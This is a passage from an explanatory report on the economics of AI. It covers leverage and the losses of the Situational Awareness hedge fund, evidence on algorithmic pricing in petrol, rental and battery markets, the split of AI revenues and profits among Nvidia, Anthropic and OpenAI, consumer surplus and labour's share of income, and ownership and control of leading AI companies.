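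best leverage = edge ÷ volatility² = 0.40 ÷ 0.50² = 1.6

Long-run growth above cash is the average gain minus a penalty for swings in value:

yearly growth rate = leverage × edge − (leverage × volatility)² ÷ 2

At a leverage of 1.6 this is 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32, which compounds to about 17% in half a year. The average gain rises in proportion to leverage, but the penalty rises with the square of leverage. At 3.2, twice the best amount, they cancel out and the fund doesn't grow. Above that, the fund's money shrinks towards nothing in the long run, even if its shares are an excellent investment.

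The same assumptions give the chance of a half-year like the one Aschenbrenner reported, if the fund keeps its leverage constant:

| Leverage | Typical half-year | Average half-year | Chance of gaining at least 439% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15% | +22% | less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 1.6 | +17% | +38% | about 1 in 280 |
| 2.5 | +12% | +65% | about 1 in 27 |
| 3.2 | 0% | +90% | about 1 in 15 |
| 4 | −18% | +123% | about 1 in 11 |

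More borrowing raises the average half-year return because a few lucky funds make very large gains. Of 100 funds with a leverage of 4, about nine would gain 439% or more, and about 56 would lose money. Brown treats the return as a warning because a fund that reports such a gain is much more likely to have borrowed too much and been lucky than to have borrowed sensibly.

His result depends on the assumed edge, and someone who foresaw the AI boom might have had a larger one. But Aschenbrenner could have been right about AI and still needed luck, because 439% would be a typical half-year return at this volatility only if the shares beat cash by about 130% a year on average and the fund had leverage of more than 5.

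The amount the fund borrowed is disputed. Son mentions reports of leverage up to 400%. According to the letter, the fund owned shares worth about 1.6 times its own money and had short positions (bets on falling prices) worth about as much as that money, for a total of 2.6 times. The match with Kelly's 1.6 is a coincidence, because Brown's figure doesn't allow for a second set of bets that can also lose.

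Both reports could be true, because leverage rises as a fund loses money. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, $160 of shares and $100 of short positions. If its shares fall by 20% and the shares it has shorted rise by 6%, it loses $38. The remaining $62 then supports about $234 of positions, or 3.8 times as much. If its shares instead fall by 35% and the shorted shares rise by 11%, the fund loses $67 of its $100, which matches the reported loss for July.

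The real falls were about that large. Faber reports that four of the fund's largest holdings at the end of March were down more than 35% that month. Software and outsourcing companies that the fund had bet against rose by 30% to 50%, according to the letter. The fund had also bet against the chip maker Micron to protect its holdings in SK Hynix and Kioxia, a Japanese competitor, but Micron fell much less than they did. Yet a regulatory filing shows that the fund had bought a lot of Micron shares by the end of June. It may have switched to betting against Micron in July, or held bets for and against it at the same time.

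### Who gained from the forced sale

A bank that lends money to buy shares requires the borrower's own stake to stay above a minimum. When prices fall too far, the bank makes a margin call, a demand for more cash, and can sell the shares if the borrower doesn't provide it. On 24 July Aschenbrenner was telling investors that it seemed a good time to add money, but within days the fund was trying to raise cash for its lenders.

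Citadel, the large investment firm run by Ken Griffin, bought about $16 billion of Situational Awareness's shares in under 24 hours, and its competitor Millennium also bid, according to 李, in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that Citadel bought only the shares financed with borrowed money and that the fund kept the rest. Some less precise reports say Citadel bought the whole public portfolio.

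Citadel paid about 10% less than the market price, a discount worth roughly $1.6 billion. Its main fund was up 0.45% for July before the deal, which came in the last week of the month, and ended July up 5.9%. *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"* (Bawa, 2026) reports that Citadel got rid of more than 80% of the risk within three weeks and that the shares kept rising afterwards, so some of the later buyers gained too. The banks benefited from a quick sale, and Brown saw no sign of the losses spreading to other firms.

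The fund lost 67% of $40 billion, or about $27 billion. Citadel's discount accounted for only about 6% of that loss. Most of the rest came from share prices moving against the fund, and people who had sold it those shares near their peak came out ahead.

To profit, Citadel needed $16 billion at short notice, and strict limits on its own risks so that it was not a forced seller itself. It had learned this in 2008, when its two largest funds lost about half their value. It did not need a better forecast of AI. A crash can therefore move AI wealth towards owners who are already large and careful, even when a smaller investor understands the technology better.

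### Why the Anthropic shares survived

The fund ended July still holding about $5 billion of Anthropic shares, which were not yet listed. According to Brown, it kept them because banks don't lend against shares that have no daily price and that the owner can't freely sell. Because the fund had not borrowed against them, no lender could take them.

But it could still have sold them to raise cash, and almost did. On the night of Wednesday 29 July it agreed to sell its Anthropic shares for $3.5 billion to a group led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia, according to 张's report on the July letter, and then withdrew the next morning. If the offer covered the whole stake, the price was about 30% below the $5 billion estimate. The money from Citadel probably made this second sale unnecessary.

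So the fund kept one of its best investments partly because it was hard to sell, and partly because another buyer appeared in time. The stake also depended on early access, since Aschenbrenner bought into Anthropic at a valuation of about $60 billion, more than a year before the general public could buy the shares. The 14.8-fold gain did not require a trading AI or a loan.

The fund has since stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and begun looking for a chief risk officer, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. In September it returned to AI shares with several hundred million dollars of options, according to 杨 in *67%暴跌后卷土重来！AI投资明星Aschenbrenner重回市场，押注SK海力士、AMD等*. The fund can lose everything it paid for an option but no more, so no bank can make a margin call on it. Options still multiply gains and losses much as borrowing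 does. Aschenbrenner expects he may one day borrow again, though less than before.

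## Pricing software in real markets

Researchers can study pricing software in real markets much more easily than trading programs, because petrol stations have to display their prices publicly while hedge funds can hide their trades.

Most of the pricing programs studied in real markets are older and much narrower than today's language models. The simplest are repricers, which online shops use to change a price automatically when a competitor changes its own. Others estimate demand from past sales or learn which prices earn the most. The main studies of petrol and rents use data that end in 2018 and 2019, before companies could give a chatbot written instructions about prices, as Fish and colleagues did in their experiments.

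Pricing software can raise prices even if it doesn't learn. Suppose one shop changes its prices once a week, and a competitor's program undercuts any new price within the hour. The slower shop wins few customers by cutting its price, so it has little reason to. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) document online retailers using programs that respond automatically to competitors' prices, and show in a model that such programs can raise prices without collusion.

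### German petrol stations

Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Since 2013, they have had to report every price change immediately to a government office, which passes it on to comparison apps. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to estimate how the software affected margins, the gap between pump prices and wholesale prices.

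Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. In a summary with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain that they tracked how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

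Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit. For example, an ambitious new manager might buy the software and also raise margins by other means. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because head offices often help pay for new technology. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

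Only stations with local competitors gained. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. This is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had merely predicted demand better, stations with no competitor nearby should have gained too, as should stations that were the only adopters in their area.

Once every station in a market had the software, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. Fast matching takes away the reward for cutting prices. Suppose two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €50 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 300 litres an hour from the other, so it earns €64 an hour until the other matches the cut. After that, each earns €40 an hour. If the lower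 price lasts ten hours, the station that cut first gains €20 when its competitor takes five hours to respond, but loses €98 when a program responds after six minutes.

In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing software, which suggests that the programs had to learn to raise margins. That draft used three signs of adoption instead of the later version's four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters, and put the average rise in margins at 9%. The average therefore depends a lot on how the researchers identify adopters. The result for markets where every station adopted depends less on this, since the draft's figure for pairs of stations was already 38%. But neither version can show whether competitors had bought the same program.

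### Software that sets rents

Many American landlords who compete for tenants use the same program, from a Texas company called RealPage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how it worked. Landlords' computer systems sent RealPage their rental applications, newly signed leases, renewal offers and expected vacancies. One model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat, and others predicted how likely a current tenant was to renew. RealPage then recommended rents to each landlord, based partly on confidential data from the others. According to the department, RealPage also built in "guardrails", rules that overrode the models in ways that tended to raise rents.

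In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) tried to measure the effect. They used press releases, archived surveys and social media profiles to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software, and matched this with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used the software.

Such software might help each landlord follow demand more closely, or it might recommend rents that maximize the landlords' combined profit. In a boom, either would lead to higher rents and more empty flats. In a recession, a landlord who follows demand should cut rents faster than others and fill more flats, and landlords using the software did this between 2008 and 2010. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more than other landlords and left more flats empty.

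Prices that follow demand can benefit both sellers and buyers. A landlord who asks $1,500 a month and waits two months for a tenant collects $15,000 in the first year. If software detects weak demand and the landlord lets the flat immediately for $1,400, the landlord collects $16,800 and the tenant saves $100 a month. *Between Efficiency and Illegality* adds that pricing software can also reduce the cost of managing stock and capacity.

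But Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination. Landlords who used the software charged more and had more empty flats in neighbourhoods where many others used the same program. If the software only followed demand, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. The number of landlords using a different program made no clear difference. Rising costs in those neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how tenants in ten cities choose between buildings. The rents were more consistent with users of the same program maximizing their joint profit than with each maximizing its own.

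They put the extra markup in 2019 at $25 a month for each of 4.2 million flats, which comes to $1.26 billion a year, although their paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion. The $25 is less than 2% of a $1,500 rent. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the Biden White House's Council of Economic Advisers, gives a much higher estimate. The housing charity NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* reports it as $70 a month per flat, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023. Rents rose between 2019 and 2023, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Both estimates cover only the cost of coordination and don't subtract what tenants gain when the software cuts rents.

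One reason to expect the smaller effect is that most apartment buildings are nearly full. If one landlord raises the rent, a full building across the street can't take the tenants who leave, so the two landlords have less competition to give up by coordinating. Sharing information could also raise rents without coordination, if it shows landlords that demand is stronger than they thought. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate this effect from that of coordination in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

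### What the RealPage cases changed

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. RealPage settled in November 2025 without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

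RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from current leases. Any limits on rent increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and a monitor will check compliance for three years.

Several landlords have settled too. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 flats, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reports. That is less than $9 per flat. LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states the same amount, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 flats and has its own pricing program. The settlement would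 stop that program from pooling data from different owners, even if they are all Willow Bridge clients.

Tenants won more in private lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large owners and managers. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). By Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate, landlords would collect that much in extra markup in less than four months. The payments alone would be a weak deterrent, and the restrictions on data probably matter more.

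Other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states wants to pursue RealPage despite the federal settlement. Washington, D.C., has its own case, but a judge cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

### Batteries that hold back for competitors

Shared software can also affect prices in markets where prices change every five minutes. Owners of large batteries in Australia buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it in the evening, when it is expensive. They set general goals, such as how much risk to take, and a program makes the offers. Programs from Tesla and Fluence run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known.

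Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, recalculated what the market price would have been if a battery had offered more power. In the evening peak, batteries held back power even when selling it would have been profitable for their owners. Those sales would have reduced the profits of other firms whose batteries used the same bidding program. The batteries operated as if those firms' profits mattered about as much as their owners' profits.

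The effect appeared only where one supplier's software controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. Eschenbaum also tried 500 comparison groups of similar batteries with different software, and none explained the behaviour as well. The estimated cost to consumers is only about $5.5 million a year, but the number of batteries is growing quickly.

Each time a battery held back in this way, its owner gave up some profit, and most of the benefit went to other firms. The owner may still gain overall if competitors' batteries also hold back at other times. But it has left the decision to a supplier that also works for its competitors, so it can't assume that the program maximizes the owner's returns.

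### A different price for each buyer

A firm can also raise its profit without any help from competitors, by estimating what each buyer would pay and setting that buyer's price accordingly. Economists call this personalised pricing. Suppose a shop buys headphones for $40 a pair and four people are interested. If it has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $80, and two of them buy. If it knows roughly what each person would pay, it can charge each of them $5 less than that:

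| | Would pay at most | Single price | Personalised price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $100 | $80 | $95 |
| Ben | $80 | $80 | $75 |
| Carla | $60 | doesn't buy | $55 |
| David | $50 | doesn't buy | $45 |
| Shop's profit | | $80 | $110 |

Anna is $15 worse off and the other three are each $5 better off, so the shoppers as a group neither gain nor lose. The shop makes $30 more. More accurate estimates would help only the shop. If it could charge each person $1 less than their limit, it would make $126, and the shoppers would keep $4 between them instead of $20. A competitor that sold the same headphones to everyone for $50 would prevent most of this.

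The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised prices on customers of the recruitment website ZipRecruiter. Assad and colleagues cite an early version of the work, in which profits rose and most customers benefited. In the version published in 2023, personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. Customers as a group were worse off, although more than 60% of them benefited.

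There is less evidence on how widely shops do this. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published the first findings of an inquiry into companies that supply pricing tools. It found that the tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements, but it did not estimate how much they changed what people paid.

Later that year, Consumer Reports and other groups asked 437 volunteers to look up the same groceries at the same time on Instacart, a delivery service. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest price for a product was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart, which ended the tests that December, said that retailers were testing prices at random without using personal data. If that is right, the volunteers did not find personalised pricing. But Dubé and Misra also began with random prices, because a firm has to see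 how different customers respond before it can estimate what each would pay.

### Laws on pricing software

In 2024 San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses landlords' private data, and other cities followed. New York State passed a similar ban in 2025, along with a law that makes companies tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Since January 2026 California has forbidden firms to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to pressure others into following such an algorithm's recommendations.

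There is little evidence yet of how these laws have affected prices. Evidence on rents will be hard to get because RealPage had already changed its program by the time it settled, so a comparison between New York and other states would miss part of the effect.

A different kind of rule, which makes market data public, has had a measurable but partly unwelcome effect. In July 2025 Australia began to publish how much energy its batteries had stored. Eschenbaum found that batteries then responded better to shortages, but that offers from batteries with the same program also moved more closely together. Germany's price reports were meant to help drivers, but Clark and Ershov note that they also let pricing programs watch every competitor.

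The German stations could legally see each other's prices, so laws against pooling private data would not have helped drivers. Clark and Ershov point out that competition law in most countries targets communication between firms, so a station that buys pricing software on its own breaks no rule. They suggest that regulators could run programs through simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts. This would work better for older programs, whose rules are fixed or learned from sales, than for language models. A language model's prices also depend on how a manager words the instructions, and a regulator can't test every wording.

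## Who has received the income from AI so far

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, which Nvidia supplies, had less than half that much revenue between them over roughly the same months.

### From customers to chip makers

Most of the money from customers enters when a person pays for a subscription or a business pays for access to a model. The AI company spends much of it on computing power, which it mostly rents from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and they buy chips from Nvidia and its competitors. The latest accounts show how much profit remains at either end of this chain:

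| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Profit or loss | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion | $56 |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$3 |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion | −$109 |

The three profit figures measure slightly different things. Nvidia's, from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), is profit after all costs and taxes. Anthropic's is its operating loss, which leaves out taxes and changes in the value of its financing. OpenAI's is an adjusted operating loss, which usually leaves out some costs as well. Dina (2026) adds in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. The gap between their revenues is therefore smaller than it looks.

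Nvidia spends about $25 to supply $100 worth of products. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue came from hyperscale customers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter through dividends and share buybacks.

The two AI companies' combined revenue of $27 billion was only a quarter of what Nvidia's data centre customers paid. Some of those customers use the chips for their own products, but much of the money came from investors, lenders and the cloud companies' older businesses. In effect, Nvidia is being paid for AI services that the public hasn't bought yet. If demand is lower than expected, the people who financed the data centres will bear most of the loss, while Nvidia's shareholders will keep what they have already received.

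Microsoft also gets paid early. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the September quarter, which is about 11% of Microsoft's total and about as much as OpenAI's entire revenue. Close to half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft has to pay for chips and electricity out of this money, so its profit is much smaller. It also depends heavily on OpenAI, which loses money. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, takes the 70% figure from Microsoft's filings.

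Amazon's largest gain has been a rise in the value of its Anthropic shares, which it would have to sell to turn the gain into cash. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of those shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, over four times Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter.

### Why strong models have not meant large profits

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that operating costs rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, which turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. In its securities filing, Anthropic mainly blames computing power bought under short contracts, which costs much more than computing power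 bought under long contracts.

The loss also includes $2 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without this expense, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. That margin is reasonable for an ordinary company but small for the owner of one of the world's strongest models.

Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion is much less informative about its business. Most of it comes from the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for Anthropic shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 and promises the lender shares that are worth $100 today. If the shares rise to $300, the company records a loss of $200, although it hasn't paid anybody more cash. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that such charges made up $94 billion of the $104 billion that Anthropic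 lost in the first nine months of the year.

AI companies' profits have been low mainly because advanced chips are scarcer than good models. When several AI companies bid for the same chips, they push up the price of computing power, and the economic rent goes to whoever controls the supply. The AI companies then compete for the same customers with models of similar strength. Anthropic's filing attributes a decrease of about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to lower prices and discounts. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% over the same period, which Dina's report attributes partly to "aggressive price cuts".

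AI companies also choose to spend heavily on their next models. Suppose a company's model brings in $100 million a month and costs $60 million to run. If the company spends another $60 million a month on training a successor, it reports a monthly loss of $20 million even though the current model makes money. It could stop training and earn $40 million a month, but probably only until a competitor released something better. OpenAI has made losses this way for years. The $21 billion loss in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) is only the gap between revenue and spending, while Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (2026) gives a total loss of about $38.5 billion from the audited accounts.

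These losses could still lead to large profits later. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and expects the long contracts to replace its expensive short ones. But the plan works only if sales keep growing quickly. At the third quarter's rate, the total equals about 13 years of revenue, and the $70 billion due within 12 months is slightly more than one year's revenue.

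### How downloadable models limit prices

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Any company with suitable computers can then run the model or rent it out. Because many companies can offer the same model, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of computing.

The owner of a better, closed model can then charge only for the difference in quality. Suppose an insurer pays clerks $4 to process each claim. A closed model could do the work for 5 cents of computing, and its mistakes would cost the insurer another 10 cents. If this were the only AI available, its owner could charge up to $3.90 per claim. Now suppose the insurer can download a model that also costs 5 cents to run but whose mistakes cost 30 cents. The insurer can process a claim for 35 cents with the downloaded model, so it will pay at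 most 25 cents to use the closed one. The owner's maximum profit per claim falls from $3.85 to 20 cents. If a new downloadable model halves the cost of mistakes to 15 cents, that profit falls to 5 cents.

An insurer that uses AI gets the savings at first, but may have to pass them on to its customers if other insurers use the same models. When customers switch to downloadable models, Nvidia loses much less than the companies that sell access to their own models, because downloadable models also need chips.

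This limit is weakest for work that only the best models can do. A company that needs an AI to find a flaw in its encryption may pay a great deal for a model that can find it, even if less capable models are free. Downloadable models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, during which their owners can charge more for the closed models. The limit also depends on someone continuing to fund models and give them away. DeepSeek could do this with High-Flyer's trading profits, but its new investors may eventually want higher returns.

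### Nordhaus's two per cent

The economist William Nordhaus studied how innovators and users divided the gains from new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001. He examined how profits changed when businesses became more productive and counted only profits above the normal return on capital. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations and that nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

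The estimate is so low because innovators initially captured only about 7% of the gain, and competitors then eroded that profit by about 20% a year. For example, if an invention saves society $100 every year, the inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. With a discount rate of 9%, all the savings are worth about $1,210 today, and the inventor's share is worth about $26, or 2.2% of the total.

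If AI follows the same pattern, its owners will receive a tiny part of its benefits. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy, and some innovators did far better than others. Even two per cent of a $50 trillion gain would be $1 trillion, enough to create many of the largest fortunes in history if only a few people received it. His estimate also leaves out the normal return on capital, so it doesn't contradict the forecast that owners will receive a larger share of national income if machines replace workers.

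### What users say AI is worth to them

Many people use AI for free, so sales don't show how much they benefit. Economists therefore estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to a user and what the user pays. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one random offer between $1 and $500. The answers fit a curve that one can write as

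share who refuse = 1 ÷ [1 + (offer ÷ median)^b]

The median is the offer that half of users would accept, and b measures how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The area under the curve, up to $500, gives the average value per user. This came to $124.50 a month, and with 115 million users the yearly total is

$124.50 × 115 million × 12 = about $172 billion

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a newer estimate of $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Since March the growth has come from new users, while the average value per user has fallen slightly.

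The total depends heavily on the minority of users who value AI most. The median was $11.48, meaning half of users would have given up AI for a month for that amount or less. The published mean and median imply that b is about 0.4, which puts about 70% of the estimated value in the part of the curve between $100 and $500. If the curve stopped at $200, the total would be about half as large. But 12% of respondents refused even $500, so the true total could also be higher.

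None of the respondents had to give anything up, which makes their answers less reliable. Each person also imagined losing AI while everyone else kept it. A student might refuse $200 mainly because classmates would still have a chatbot, and the class as a whole might lose much less if nobody had one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers receive most of the benefit, because the consumer surplus far exceeds the $14.2 billion they use for revenue. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate that found a similar gap, with a surplus of $97 billion in 2024 and US revenue of about $7 billion. But the $14.2 billion is a July 2025 forecast of what consumers worldwide would pay that year. At their third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would take in $108 billion a year, although much of that comes from businesses and other countries.

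Users have almost certainly gained more than the owners of AI models have earned in operating profit, since Anthropic and OpenAI have made losses. It is less clear whether users have gained more than the whole industry. Nvidia's profit is running at about $261 billion a year, well above the estimated surplus of American users. A fair comparison would also count the gains of businesses and foreign users, which nobody has measured as carefully.

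### Why workers' share has fallen

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times, which expects 2026 to be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) gives the share as a percentage of gross domestic product, which in principle equals gross domestic income.

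The other 50.4% includes profit, but also wear and tear on machines and buildings, taxes such as sales tax, the earnings of the self-employed, and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. A narrower measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), covers businesses outside farming and leaves out government and owner-occupied homes. On this measure labour received 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

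Most of the fall in labour's share of US national income happened before generative AI. Labour received 66.2% at the end of 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010 (Phillips, 2026). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't have caused the drop of at least seven points before then. GDN Online lists weaker trade unions, the move of well-paid factory jobs abroad and earlier automation among the causes.

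AI might have contributed to the recent decline. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 2.1% while hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. When pay grows more slowly than output, workers usually end up with a smaller share. But the same thing happens if companies raise their prices, or if workers have trouble finding other jobs and can't ask for more. A single quarter's figure is also weak evidence because it may be revised. The bureau first put the second quarter at 52.9%, then at 52.8%, and must have raised it later, because the record low is now 53.0%.

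AI can also reduce labour's share without replacing anyone. Nvidia's profit has roughly doubled in a year, an increase of about $130 billion a year at the current rate. In an economy that produces a little over $30 trillion, this would lower labour's share by about 0.2 percentage points if wages stayed the same. But Nvidia can explain only a small part of the rise in total corporate profits, which was $400.9 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter alone. The labour share therefore can't yet show whether AI has pushed the elasticity of substitution above 1.

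### Who owns the shares

Company profits reach people mainly through share ownership. If an AI boom added $1 trillion to the value of American households' shares, divided in proportion to Trammell and Patel's ownership figures, the richest 1% would gain $540 billion, or about $400,000 per household. The poorer half would gain $10 billion, or about $150 per household. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, similarly argues that across the whole economy, most Americans own too little to benefit much.

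Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 created fortunes much faster than its profits could have. Its seven founders each own shares worth more than $20 billion, and separate voting rights help them keep control, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). Current and former employees held options and shares worth almost $250 billion at the listing price of $83. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of them have more than $10 million each. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, had invested $435 million and now has about $7 billion.

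Ordinary savers are likely to own some of Anthropic too, as index funds and workplace pension plans buy its shares over time (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). But these funds will pay the market price, whereas Sound Ventures had already made about 16 times its money. Savers will gain only if Anthropic does better than investors already expect.

None of this increase in wealth counts as income in the national accounts, because a rise in share prices is not production. The accounts may even show a rise in labour's share of US income, because they treat the gain from many employee stock options as wages when the employee exercises them. Anthropic's 1.8 billion options were worth about $144 billion at the listing price. If employees exercised all of them in one year, and all of them counted as wages, labour's share would rise by almost half a percentage point, although the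 money would go to a few thousand people.

### What researchers expect

Many AI researchers worry that AI could worsen inequality. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, the top two of four options, about AI making economic inequality worse by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals.

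The question measures how worried people are, not how much inequality they expect. Two researchers could both choose "substantial" even if one expected the richest 1% to own slightly more and the other expected them to own nearly everything. Most respondents were experts on AI, not on the distribution of wealth. Trammell and Patel's forecast of a Gini coefficient of about 0.95 for income is much more precise, but it applies only after full automation.

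### Which figures would change first

Rising prices and profit margins at AI companies would probably be the earliest sign in the accounts that their owners were keeping more of the gains. Anthropic and OpenAI are currently cutting prices. If one of them could raise prices for several quarters without losing customers to competitors or downloadable models, it would have the market power it now lacks. At Nvidia's margin of 56%, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have produced about $9.5 billion of profit. If Nvidia's margin fell while AI companies' margins rose, that would suggest income was moving from chip makers to the owners of models.

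Share prices could react sooner, but they reflect investors' hopes as well as profits. The Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates of the richest Americans' wealth would follow share prices a few months later. The labour share would probably take the longest to show a clear effect, because it can move by half a point for reasons unrelated to AI. A fall of several points within two or three years, together with rising margins at companies that use AI to replace staff, would be much harder to explain without AI.

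## Who controls the leading AI companies, and their political spending

Shares in an AI company give investors a claim on its profits, but often little say over what its AI does. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic but have no ordinary votes. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI but appoints none of its directors. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, so anyone who wanted to use the strongest AI for private ends would need the support of the people who choose the directors.

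Charters and share classes, most of which are public, are good evidence of who formally has that power but weaker evidence of who has influence. Anthropic, for example, needs computing power from Google and Amazon, so it may listen to both companies even though neither can vote.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The charter doesn't define "unduly" or give anyone outside OpenAI a way to enforce the promise.

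The limit on investors' profits that OpenAI introduced in March 2019 was more concrete. OpenAI said its first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Directors with a financial stake could not vote on payouts or on other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

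OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, and Altman reportedly said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits. But in 2023 The Economist reported that the 100-fold cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it about every four years. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps and gave ordinary shares to investors, employees and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

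According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the company at that time, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. OpenAI has raised more money since, so these percentages are probably somewhat lower now.

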